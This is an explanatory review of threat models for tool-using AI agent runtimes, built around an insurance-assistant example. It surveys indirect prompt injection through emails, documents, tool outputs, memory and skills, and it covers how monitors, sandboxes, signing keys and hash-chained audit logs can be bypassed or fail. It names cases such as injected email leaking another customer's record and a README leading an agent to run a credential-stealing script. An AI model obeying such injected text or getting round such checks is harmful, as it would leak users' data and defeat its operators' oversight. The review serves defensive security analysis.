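# Threat models for tool-using AI agent runtimes: what an attacker who controls the inputs can do, and what detection rates leave out

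## What is an agent runtime, and what does a threat model for one contain?

A large language model by itself only produces text. For it to answer a letter or move a file, other software has to give it input, read its output and carry out the action the output specifies. That software is the agent runtime, and the model and runtime together form an agent. A tool is anything the runtime can do in response to the model's output, such as searching a mailbox or running a command. A threat model states what a system's designers want to protect, what an attacker can do and know, and which attacks the designers exclude. Security papers usually give one near the start, often in under a page, and their results depend on it.

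*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of a runtime: a prompt builder that assembles the model's input, a parser that reads its output, a dispatcher that calls the tools, a memory writer, a network client, a loader for third-party add-ons and a permission gate. The paper covers agents that people install on their own computers, where every part runs with the full privileges of the person who started the program. An agent can be unsafe even if each part works correctly. For example, the parser may drop the model's refusal of a dangerous request, or the permission gate may run after the action it should have stopped.

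### One turn of the loop

For example, a clerk at an insurance company might use an assistant with tools to read email, look up customer records and send email. Each record contains the customer's policy renewal date, home address and bank details. A customer emails to ask when their policy renews, and the clerk tells the assistant to reply.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source runtime and sets out its turn as an algorithm, which roughly fits the insurance assistant. The runtime first builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the clerk's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools and any relevant memory. The model then returns either a final answer or one or more proposed tool calls. Here it proposes to read the customer's email. The runtime has not read the email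 yet, because a proposal is only text naming a tool and its arguments.

The runtime then checks the call and either allows it, denies it, or asks a human. In Agentao, the order of the rules matters. Operations that the runtime never permits come first, then a ban on writing if the session is read-only, then denials specific to this run, then the host application's rules, and finally the presets of the active permission mode. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative, and it does reject malformed calls and unknown tools. But if a known tool matches no rule and has no flag requiring confirmation, the call goes ahead. If an insurer forgot both the rule and the flag for its email tool, its assistant could send email without approval.

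The runtime executes the calls that passed, logs the decision and the result, cleans up the tool output and appends it to the context. If a call was denied, the runtime appends a message saying so. The model then runs again on the longer context, and this repeats until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The insurance assistant takes four rounds to read the email, look up the record, send the reply and report back to the clerk.

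Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the model's part of this into one line:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

At step $t$, the model $f$ samples an action $a_t$ given the user's prompt $p$, the trajectory $Tr_{t-1}$ of all earlier actions and their tool outputs, and the memory $M_t$. When the insurance assistant proposes its reply, the trajectory already contains a stranger's email and a private record. Both are in the same context as the clerk's request, and nothing in the formula prevents the email from influencing the action as strongly as the request does.

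### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates two forms by where the text comes from. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, such as a dishonest clerk who types a request meant to override the insurer's standing instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant and plants the text in something the assistant will read later, such as an email.

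*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and described a possible attack on an assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and can send email. An attacker could use such an assistant to steal data without any human taking part. By October 2026, the firm Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. This finding shows that attackers are trying to manipulate assistants, but not how often they succeed.

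The term "prompt injection" is older than the indirect form of the attack. Simon Willison, the developer often credited with the term, traces it to another writer's post of 13 May 2022, four months before his own. That post asked whether one could do to a language model what SQL injection does to a database, and people still use the comparison.

### Why the model has no boundary to enforce

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form, the website pastes it into a query, and the database runs part of it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the developer fixes the structure of the query first, and the database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, not a command.

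David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which he published in December 2025, explains that a database engine handles commands and values differently, so a developer can enforce the distinction. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far. A recruiter's system might instruct a model to score a CV and then paste in the CV. If the CV contains a hidden line asking for approval, the model processes that line as more text to predict from. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or mark which passages are data, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish between the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may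 never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

NIST also compares prompt injection to SQL injection. It says the two flaws are alike, which doesn't conflict with David C's warning about the remedy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) adds that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, whereas natural language has no grammar that marks a sentence as a command to be obeyed.

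This argument undercuts any promise that the model will always refuse injected instructions. It doesn't show that any particular injection will work, and Narisetty and colleagues grant that some defences inside the model keep success rates low for fixed sets of attacks.

David C instead proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a high-privilege program that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Here, the assistant can open every customer's record because it works with the clerk's access, but it also reads the words of a stranger who may open none. The designer should therefore assume the worst case, in which the attacker controls the tools directly, and limit what the tools will do. Official advice is similar. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*,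 the NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026 calls for sandboxing (running the agent in a confined environment), human oversight and tightly controlled access.

### Detectors and reference monitors

Suppose the customer's email contains a hidden instruction to look up another customer's record and include it in the reply. The insurer could try to stop this at two places.

A detector labels things as attacks or as benign. It might scan the incoming email and, if it recognises the instruction, keep the email away from the model. If it misses the instruction, the model may comply, and a detector that scans only incoming mail can't catch what the model does next. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. Narisetty and colleagues note that a detector that is itself a language model is also open to injection. Detectors can also mistake benign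 instructions for attacks. Siu and colleagues object to definitions that count every instruction inside an email or document as an attack, since the clerk may have said "do what my manager's email asks". The same request to delete a file can be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who made it and for what task.

A reference monitor checks whether the policy allows a proposed action, not whether the action is part of an attack. If the policy lets the assistant open only the record of the customer whose email it is answering, the monitor denies a lookup of any other customer's record, whether the proposal came from an injection or a model error.

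The weak point is then the policy. A rule that the assistant may reply only to the sender of the email does nothing here, because the sender is the attacker. Checking the clerk's own permissions doesn't help either, because the clerk is allowed to open both records. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which describes a monitor of this type, acknowledges that its tools for reviewing a policy cannot make up for one that permits too much. A better rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that David C quotes, is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading the customer's email, the assistant could then do only what that customer could do. This would also prevent some legitimate work, such as comparing two households' policies for the clerk, once the email is in the context.

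The idea of a reference monitor comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of those people could write their own programs, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of them might be hostile. The monitor would check every reference that a program made to data, devices or other programs, and it had to meet three requirements:

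- It must be tamperproof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. For the insurance assistant, no email may be able to change the policy.
- It must always be invoked. If the assistant also had a command line from which it could send mail, a check on the email tool alone would fail this requirement.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two hold.

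Anderson applied the requirements to a real operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to verify, is also a reason to prefer a short set of fixed rules over a second language model for judging each action.

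### The parts of a threat model

Anderson's method was to define the threats a system must be secure against, then design the protection. Published threat models for agent runtimes differ in layout, but most contain the same six parts.

| Part | What it states | The insurance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the designers want to protect | Customer records, the mailbox, the accuracy of what goes out in the insurer's name, the audit log |
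| Attacker's goal | What would count as a successful attack | Another customer's record reaches the attacker |
| Capability | What the attacker controls | The text of emails sent to the insurer, but not the clerk's requests |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows | The assistant's tools and its policy, but not the contents of the records |
| Trusted components | What must work correctly for any result to hold | The runtime, the policy, the operating system, the identification of senders, the clerk |
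| Exclusions | Attacks on which the result has no bearing | A break-in at the insurer's servers, a dishonest clerk, tampering with the model's training, leaks through timing |

The goal row omits attacks that make a system unavailable and attacks that turn it to forbidden uses, both of which NIST lists. A designer who cares about those has to add them. The knowledge row can range from an attacker who knows almost nothing to one who knows everything. The usual term for the latter is "white-box", but its meaning varies between papers.

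The model is not among the trusted components, and most authors exclude it deliberately. Jin and colleagues treat it as unreliable but not malicious. It may misread a policy or be tricked into following an instruction. *AGATE* (2026), another runtime defence design, disregards a model's own statement that an action is safe or approved.

"Trusted" here means only that the result fails if the component fails. Threat models tend to trust the runtime, yet Zhang and colleagues collected 446 publicly disclosed security advisories about the source code of a single runtime, OpenClaw. *Agent libOS* (2026) also trusts the human operator when they approve a request, so a clerk who clicks "yes" to everything breaks an assumption even though the software has done what its designers promised. Narisetty and colleagues treat the user's own input as trustworthy, with the caveat that this can be wrong. For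 example, a clerk might paste in a paragraph from somewhere else.

Suppose the insurer tests its assistant with a thousand malicious emails and no record leaks. That result applies to the threat model in the table above, which relies on senders being identified correctly. If attackers can forge the sender's address, the rule about whose record the assistant may open will pick the wrong customer, and the thousand tests don't cover that case. If the clerk is dishonest, the attack arrives through a channel that nobody tested. The software is the same in all three cases, so a vendor and a critic who assume different threat models could disagree about this assistant and both have their facts right. Narisetty and colleagues remark that "disagreements about defense effectiveness are often disagreements about the model", meaning the threat model.

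Even inside the table, a clean test proves less than it seems to. Anderson pointed out that when a team employed by the military to break into its own computers failed, the security of the system was still unknown. *Agent libOS* treats a denial as evidence only that the runtime blocked one particular action, since the same effect may still be possible by another route. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) warns that a detection rate of 1.000 on four named kinds of failure does not imply 1.000 on the attacks that its threat model excludes.

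## What can an adversary do by controlling prompts, documents and tool outputs?

Threat models differ a lot in how much of an agent's input they let an attacker write. Alfredo Metere's *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, which compares OpenClaw with a hardened version called enclawed, makes the broadest assumption discussed here. Metere's attacker controls any string the runtime processes, including chat messages, parts of retrieved documents, tool outputs and even prompts from the operator who runs the system. Metere assumes the attacker cannot compromise the runtime's process, the keys it uses to verify add-ons, the audit log files or the cryptography.

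Most other authors trust the user. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that re-runs the agent with the instructions in tool outputs toned down, and blocks any tool calls the agent no longer makes. The attacker can write anything a tool returns, but not the user's input or the system prompt. The attacker in *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) has nearly the same limits. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), contestants could fill only one fixed slot in one data source, such as the message field of a tool's output. The attacker in *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) is an ordinary vendor, buyer or code contributor who writes only where that role normally writes. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests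 four attackers separately, each with a single channel.

| Paper | Channels the attacker controls | Inputs trusted | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metere | Any string the runtime processes, operator prompts included | No text at all | A mismatch between the agent's actions and its audit log |
| Ruan and colleagues | One at a time: the user's task, external content, stored memory or a skill | The user's task, except where the attacker writes it | An unauthorised action, disclosure or change of state |
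| He and colleagues | Anything tools return, at any step | User input and system prompt | Tool calls that serve the attacker's task |
| Alpay and Alpay | Retrieved content and tool outputs | User request and system prompt | Revealing a secret, obeying an override or choosing a forbidden action |
| Dziemian and colleagues | A fixed part of one data source | The rest of the conversation | A specified harmful action, usually hidden from the user |
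| Zhang, Bertran and colleagues | The content that the attacker's role normally writes | User and system prompts, other people's data | A wrong decision or value within the user's own task |

A paper's results don't cover attacks through the inputs in its third column, and a broad entry in the second column doesn't guarantee broad tests. Metere's attacker may write a tool output, for example, but the paper leaves indirect injection through unchecked tool outputs to future work. Its experiments send scripted messages through the runtime instead of letting a model read hostile text and decide what to do, so they don't measure how a model responds to a hostile tool output.

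### Who can write to each channel, and for how long

The user's prompt is the hardest channel for an outsider to reach, because it usually takes a dishonest user or a stolen account. Users can also paste in hostile text, a possibility that *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) rules out. Text in the prompt influences the agent as long as it stays in the context, normally one session. The operator's standing instructions enter every session, so an attacker who controls them can influence the agent until someone changes the instructions.

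Retrieved documents are much easier for an attacker to control. Anyone with an email address can write to the insurer's inbox, though fewer people can edit its internal wiki. A planted document can affect every session that retrieves it until someone deletes it. An attacker may not need many. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites an experiment in which five planted documents in a collection of over 10,000 corrupted the targeted answers more than 90% of the time.

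Documents often arrive as tool outputs, so the two channels overlap. Alpay and Alpay separate them because the result of a database lookup or a workflow call is closer to execution, since it often describes what the agent should do next. A developer decides the format of such a result, but strangers may fill in its fields, as when a customer enters a home address. Agents with a command line read even more text of uncertain origin. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Across 19 models, the average attack success rate per run was 19.6% when scored by a language model and 15.4% when scored by automatic checks. Unlike a single tool output, which lasts only for the session, a poisoned database record comes back whenever the agent looks it up.

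Tool descriptions and skills enter the context differently. A description explains to the model what a tool does, and a skill is a file of instructions that the agent loads for some type of work. Both come from their publishers and influence the agent until someone removes or replaces them. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reviews a demonstration in which a tampered copy of a legitimate skill, which the user had installed as a trusted resource, got Claude to run an attacker's command. To tamper with a description or skill, an attacker normally has to compromise a supplier, which many threat models rule out.

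An agent usually writes its own stored memory, so anyone whose text it reads might get something into that memory. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Chang and colleagues also review, a user asked for a summary of a document and got one, but the document also led Copilot to store a malicious instruction that affected later conversations. Chu points out that such an attack can happen without any session looking suspicious, because the first log contains an ordinary write to memory and the later one an ordinary read. In a variation described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher who didn't own the agent persuaded it to keep a link in its memory to a document the researcher could still edit. The researcher could then change the agent's instructions without touching its memory again.

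Ruan and colleagues begin their memory tests with the malicious entry already in place. Their results show what happens when an agent retrieves the entry, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to plant it.

The last channel is messages from other agents working on the same job. The sender may be hostile, or it may have read an attacker's text and passed it on. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) compares a hostile agent inside such a group with weaker attackers. The hostile agent succeeded more often than text added to the user's input in almost every environment, and slightly more often than corrupted tool outputs. One likely reason is that an agent can adapt its persuasion, whereas the injected text in those tests was fixed. A message lasts for the joint task, or longer if the recipient stores it.

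### What control of a string gives the attacker

An attacker who controls a string can influence which action the model proposes and with what arguments. Ruan and colleagues write one step of the agent in a way that shows where this influence can fail:

$$c_t = \phi_H(\tau_t, \rho), \qquad y_t \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad a_t = \psi_H(y_t, \tau_t, \rho)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the history of the task so far and $\rho$ is the stored memory and skills. The runtime $H$ builds the context $c_t$ from them with its function $\phi_H$, and the model $M_\theta$ samples an output $y_t$. The runtime's other function, $\psi_H$, then turns that output into an executed action $a_t$, changes it, blocks it or requests confirmation. The attacker controls only part of $\tau_t$ or $\rho$. The runtime may leave the attacker's text out of $c_t$, the text may have no effect on $y_t$, and the runtime may block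 the resulting output.

Models often ignore planted text. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues had another model label a sample of attacked runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no extra defence. Claude followed the planted text in 12.0% of the runs, explicitly resisted it in 44.3%, and showed no sign of engaging with it in 43.4%.

Alpay and Alpay put the stages together in a bound on the risk that a forbidden action is carried out:

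$$R^{\text{exec}} \le r\,\bigl(q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,\delta\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the forbidden instruction is still visible to the model after any filtering, and $p_{\text{open}}$ is the probability that the model then proposes the action. $\delta$ covers the case in which the model proposes the action without having seen the instruction, and $r$ is the probability that a later check misses a forbidden proposal. Suppose that half the attacks get through the filter, the model proposes the action in a fifth of those and never proposes it otherwise, and the check misses one proposal in ten. The risk is then at most 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. This bound holds only if $r$ is the miss rate for the proposals that this attacker causes, because a check that misses one in ten overall might miss every proposal of one particular kind.

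Permissions set a firmer limit. In the authorisation scheme of *Overlaying Governance* (2026), an agent that reads a malicious document still can't push code to a repository unless someone has separately delegated that access. But the attacker may not need extra access. As *Kairos* (2026) notes, an agent that follows injected instructions is a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own permissions on someone else's behalf. The insurance assistant has to send email to do its job, so an attacker may only want to change the recipient or the contents.

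Zhang, Bertran and colleagues built their attacks around this problem. In one case, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The refund tool is the right one to call in either case, and only the amount differs. The average attack success rate was 15.4% with Progent, a defence that restricts tool calls to a policy, and 17.0% with no defence.

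The text can also work without giving a command. Without a defence, attacks that misstated the rule for making the decision succeeded in 21.2% of runs, compared with 15.0% for attacks that directly stated the outcome the attacker wanted. For example, the buyer may be more likely to get a refund by inventing a refund policy than by demanding the money.

### What attackers want

The attacker's goal that gets the most attention is a consequential action, such as a payment, a deletion or a change to software. He and colleagues split these actions by whether the attacker needs a tool that the user's task does not. If a request to summarise email ends in a bank transfer, removing the transfer tool would have prevented it. If the user asked for a transfer and the attacker changes the account number, removing the tool would also block the user's task. They consider this second type harder to defend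 against.

Disclosing data often requires an action too, because the agent has to send the data somewhere. In one of Chang and colleagues' cases, a user asked an agent to fix a publicly reported software issue, and the report led the agent to copy information from private repositories into a public proposal for a code change. The attack was designed to leave the requested work intact, so a user who checked only the fix could have missed the leak. In most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack had to be concealed to count as successful.

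An attacker may also want the agent to do an unrelated task, such as writing an advertisement instead of summarising an invoice. A defence that compares the agent's actions with a plan has a better chance of catching this if the new task needs different tools.

An attacker can distort the answer to the user's own question without a new tool. For example, the agent may still summarise an invoice but report $50 where the invoice shows $500. Authors disagree about whether to count this. He and colleagues exclude attacks that work through text alone. *CounterSteer* (2026) counts attacker-chosen content in a tool-call argument that the attacker targeted, but not injected text that leaks into another legitimate call. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) includes manipulated outcomes, such as buying a copy of a watch instead of the real brand, but excludes false content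 that would also deceive a person.

The invented refund policy might fall under that last exclusion, since a human clerk could believe it. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues count it as an attack because they ask whether a source has the authority to settle the decision it tries to influence, and a buyer has no authority over refund policy. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a lie about the damage would be misinformation rather than prompt injection.

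Denial of service, where the attacker wants the agent to stop working, appears least often. Chu explains that agents are seldom the main target of such attacks, though they might still matter to an insurer that relies on its assistant to answer claims.

### Four dimensions for placing an attacker

Chu's survey describes each attacker by four properties:

- Position is where the attacker stands. An external attacker can only place content where the agent may find it, a semi-trusted one has legitimate but limited access, and a supply-chain attacker can compromise the models, tools or frameworks that the system is built from.
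- Knowledge runs from black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, to white-box, which Chu defines as full access.
- The goal is to break confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- Persistence separates a single interaction from a campaign over many sessions.

The customer who emails the insurer to obtain someone else's record is an external attacker who probably has black-box access, wants confidential data, and finishes in one exchange. If the same customer tries to plant a rule in the assistant's memory, the attack differs only in that it persists across sessions, but a defence that examines each session separately may no longer be enough.

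The framework helps identify what an author forgot to specify, but it is coarse. The "external" category covers both a stranger who can send one email and a contractor who can edit the company wiki. The goals also overlap, because emailing a private record to a stranger breaks confidentiality through an action the user never wanted.

Chang and colleagues instead classify the injected text, the user's task and the system that receives the text together, using nine dimensions. These dimensions include whether the system trusts the source, whether the attack needs several pieces of text, and whether it aims to change the agent's stored state. They also examined nine benchmarks and found that, even combined, the benchmarks had no test for 13% of the possible pairings of categories.

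Chu searched until April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions. Chang and colleagues' November review includes two benchmarks that test poisoned memory, so that gap has begun to close.

### Why success rates from two papers may not be comparable

Contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition saw the conversation up to the point where their text went in, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. Over 271,588 attempts, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' attacker seems to have done better with less information. That attacker doesn't know the user's task and can't watch the agent, but the attacks succeeded in 11.1% to 23.2% of runs, depending on the model, when there was no defence.

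The two percentages have different denominators. The competition counted every failed attempt, including those by inexperienced contestants, and in 34 of its 41 scenarios the agent's reply also had to conceal the attack. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues counted only attacks that had passed their review, and paired each one with a task that depended on the decision under attack. The models and goals also differed. We therefore can't use these figures to tell which agents are safer or how much the contestants' extra knowledge helped.

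Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, because real attackers would see less than the contestants did. That is reasonable with respect to access, but a success rate averaged over all contestants isn't an upper bound on what the best of them can do. A real attacker may also be able to try more than once.

Even for a single model, attack success rates can vary greatly between tests. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports a 22% success rate against GPT-5 for attacks collected in an earlier email competition. In other agent benchmarks, attacks on the same model had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time.

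Comparisons within one paper are safer. No fixed attacks succeeded against the defence that He and colleagues tested, but 6.6% of attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5 when the attacker knew the defence and could watch the agent's responses. Ruan and colleagues report results by channel. With their defence in place, attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time through the user's task, 10.2% through skills, 6.7% through memory and 1.0% through external content. The attacks differ between channels, so these results don't isolate the effect of the channel. Still, an operator who saw only the rate for external content would have little idea of the other three.

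### When the user tells the agent to follow the file

Suppose a user tells an agent to "complete the to-do list in this file", and an attacker who can edit the file adds an item. If the agent completes that item, it is unclear whether this counts as an attack on the agent, because the agent was following the user's instruction.

He and colleagues exclude this case, because the user has already asked the agent to act on the file's contents and the attacker doesn't have to steer it away from that request. Their defence looks for tool calls caused by the external text and not by the user's intent, but here the user's intent supports whatever is on the list. The exclusion is narrow. If the user asks the agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, an attack that changes which of them gets the email is excluded, but one that makes the agent email Carol is still in scope.

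Other authors count very similar cases as attacks. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes tasks in which the user asks the agent to follow a project's README, the file that explains how to install and run it, step by step. The attack succeeds if the agent runs a credential-stealing script without first reviewing it. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) likewise treats agents' trust in project documentation as a vulnerability. Chang and colleagues accept that a sentence in a document becomes a legitimate command when the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions. But they say that the user's task and the system's policy limit any authority the user delegates, and they classify as prompt injection a malicious setup guide that a user asked Claude to follow.

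The disagreement is mostly about how much the user authorised. Under Siu and colleagues' definition, an indirect injection requires both an unauthorised source and an action that doesn't serve the user's objective. Stealing the credentials serves the objective if it was "do what the file says", but not if it was to get the software running, which is much closer to what people mean when they ask for help with an installation. A to-do list is harder to judge because its items may have no common purpose to check them against.

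He and colleagues reasonably exclude this situation, because their defence works by attributing actions to the user or to external text, and that attribution gives the wrong answer here. But the situation isn't rare. Following a README is normal when installing software, and the insurer's clerk might well ask the assistant to work through a shared spreadsheet that outside brokers can edit. The insurer would have to restrict who can edit the spreadsheet, or limit what its entries can make the assistant do. For example, it could let an entry request a renewal letter but not a change of bank details.

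## What is the adversary assumed unable to do, and what keeps those assumptions true?

A threat model also states what the attacker is assumed to be unable to do. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, for example, doesn't test whether someone could break into the runtime's process or steal its signing keys. It leaves those attacks to other controls, which the system's operator has to supply.

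A detection rate therefore depends on the assumptions holding. Suppose a detector catches every attack that stays within them and none that break them. If one attack in twenty breaks an assumption, the detector catches 95% overall. But an attacker who keeps failing with hostile emails has a reason to try a malicious plugin instead, so a better detector may increase the share of attacks that break an assumption.

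### The host, the keys, the log, the cryptography and the enforcement layer

| The attacker cannot | Control meant to keep this true | What a clean result is worth if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise the host process | Process isolation | Nothing, because the attacker can switch the detector off or change its verdicts |
| Steal or replace the signing keys | Keys in dedicated hardware, and a list of trusted signers that locks at startup | An "approved" plugin may be the attacker's |
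| Alter the audit log's storage | Write-once storage | A log that matches events may be one that the attacker edited to match |
| Break the cryptography | Validated cryptographic software or hardware | Signatures and hashes no longer prove who wrote a record or whether it changed |
| Bypass or change the enforcement layer | Operating-system controls beneath it, and separation of duties over its policy | The result covers only actions that went through the layer |

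Process isolation stops one program from reading or changing another's memory and files, and agent sandboxes often rely on containers for it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes four patched flaws, each checked against the US vulnerability database. One of them, in the container software runc, let a specially built container reach the host's file system. If the insurer had kept its detector on an affected host, an attacker might have been able to alter the detector, however well it had scored in tests.

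Plugins may also share a process with the code meant to restrict them. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), the first paper on the hardened version of OpenClaw, lists bugs that Metere found and fixed during development. In one, a hostile plugin could replace the check on its own network connections. In another, code that ran after startup could replace the list of signers whose plugins the runtime accepts. The strict version of enclawed now locks that list at startup, while the open version still permits changes. Locking the list doesn't help if someone steals a trusted signer's private key, which is a reason to keep keys in dedicated hardware.

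The audit log in enclawed is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and the fingerprint of each record $r_i$ also depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Editing record 40 changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one in record 41. But deleting the last ten records leaves a valid, shorter chain, and Metere acknowledges that the chain alone can't reveal the deletion. The fingerprint formula contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every later fingerprint. Write-once storage prevents both deletion and rewriting because it accepts new records without letting anyone change or delete old ones. However, it protects only the records that have reached it, and a compromised runtime can send it false ones.

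Validated cryptography means an accredited process has checked the module against a standard, such as the US government's FIPS 140-3. Validation is little evidence that the code using the module is correct. In an early version of enclawed, two simultaneous writes could both use the same previous fingerprint and break the chain, although nothing was wrong with SHA-256.

One defence in Rashidi's survey cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, assuming that nobody compromises the enforcement layer, the part of the runtime that blocks forbidden actions. In enclawed, the network guard doesn't cover native code that calls the operating system directly, or separate programs that the agent starts. Metere tells deployers to add network controls in the operating system's kernel, below the runtime.

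Attackers can get through these layers in commercial products too. Rashidi describes the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, which had a category for coding agents. Contestants had to cross a security boundary through ordinary use of the agent, for example by having it open a repository they controlled. Getting the model to produce bad text didn't count, and neither did attacks on agents running without permission checks. One entry broke OpenAI's Codex and two broke Cursor. Several attempts against Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code used flaws the vendors already knew about.

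### When the operator is the attacker

Suppose an administrator at the insurer uses the assistant to replace a customer's bank details with the administrator's own. The administrator has permission to edit customer records, so the runtime approves the change, carries it out and logs it correctly.

The central check in enclawed compares $D$, the changes that really happened, with $S$, the changes logged as successful, and raises an alarm if they differ. Here both contain the same entry, so $D = S$. They would also contain that entry if the customer had asked for the change, so a check that uses only $D$ and $S$ can't tell whether the customer did. A more detailed log might help an investigator who recognises the account number, but it wouldn't help the comparison, which can only establish that the record is true.

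*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* therefore excludes collusion by operators and names separation of duties as the control for it, which means splitting a sensitive task so that no single person can complete it. The insurer could require a second employee to approve every change of bank details, and could give control of the policy and the log to people who don't use the assistant. Software can then check for the second approval, which a dishonest administrator can't supply alone. The insurer still has to assume that the two people don't collude and that the second one reads what they approve, but both assumptions are easier to believe than that every administrator is honest.

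The runtime can't by itself ensure that different people request and approve an action. In enclawed, certain actions wait in a queue for human approval, but its threat model describes a single user with the organisation's highest level of trust. If the person who makes a request can also approve it, the queue doesn't provide an independent check.

According to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in the survey also assumes that the person who writes the policy is honest. A dishonest writer could permit the action in advance. Honest writers also make mistakes. One of the surveyed studies tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% failed, depending on the type of bypass.

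### Suppliers of tools and plugins

Authors disagree about whether to trust the people who supply tools. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, assume that the server is not malicious and runs its tools as published. Their attacker is a remote user with no special privileges who can call the tools and read public code. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, trust the agent's core, the operating system and the model, but one of their three attackers distributes malicious plugins or compromises the places people download them from. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) calls malicious servers a primary threat.

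Zha and colleagues ask whether servers have flaws that an outsider could exploit, and their assumption suits that question. Their analysis of 10,121 servers produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. They tried to reproduce 150 of these, from a sample of 100 servers, and succeeded with 124. Nineteen of the 124 depended on a combination of tools, as when a restriction in one tool doesn't cover a file that another has written. One confirmed flaw, in a widely used server for controlling a browser, was initially counted as out of scope, but a later patch fixed the same behaviour.

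In an earlier study, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 open-source servers and reported conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. A poisoned tool's description typically contains hidden instructions that manipulate the model.

Both percentages come from smaller groups than the 1,899 servers. In the paper's June 2025 version, the conventional scan covered the 583 servers with at least ten GitHub stars and found vulnerabilities in 42. The most common type was an exposed password or key, which suggests carelessness more than malice. The scan for poisoned tools needed a working installation of each server, so Hasan and colleagues tried it on a random sample of 83 and got it to run on 73. The 5.5% is therefore four servers, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The scanner flagged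 only potential poisoning.

In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. It also found that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to control who may use a service.

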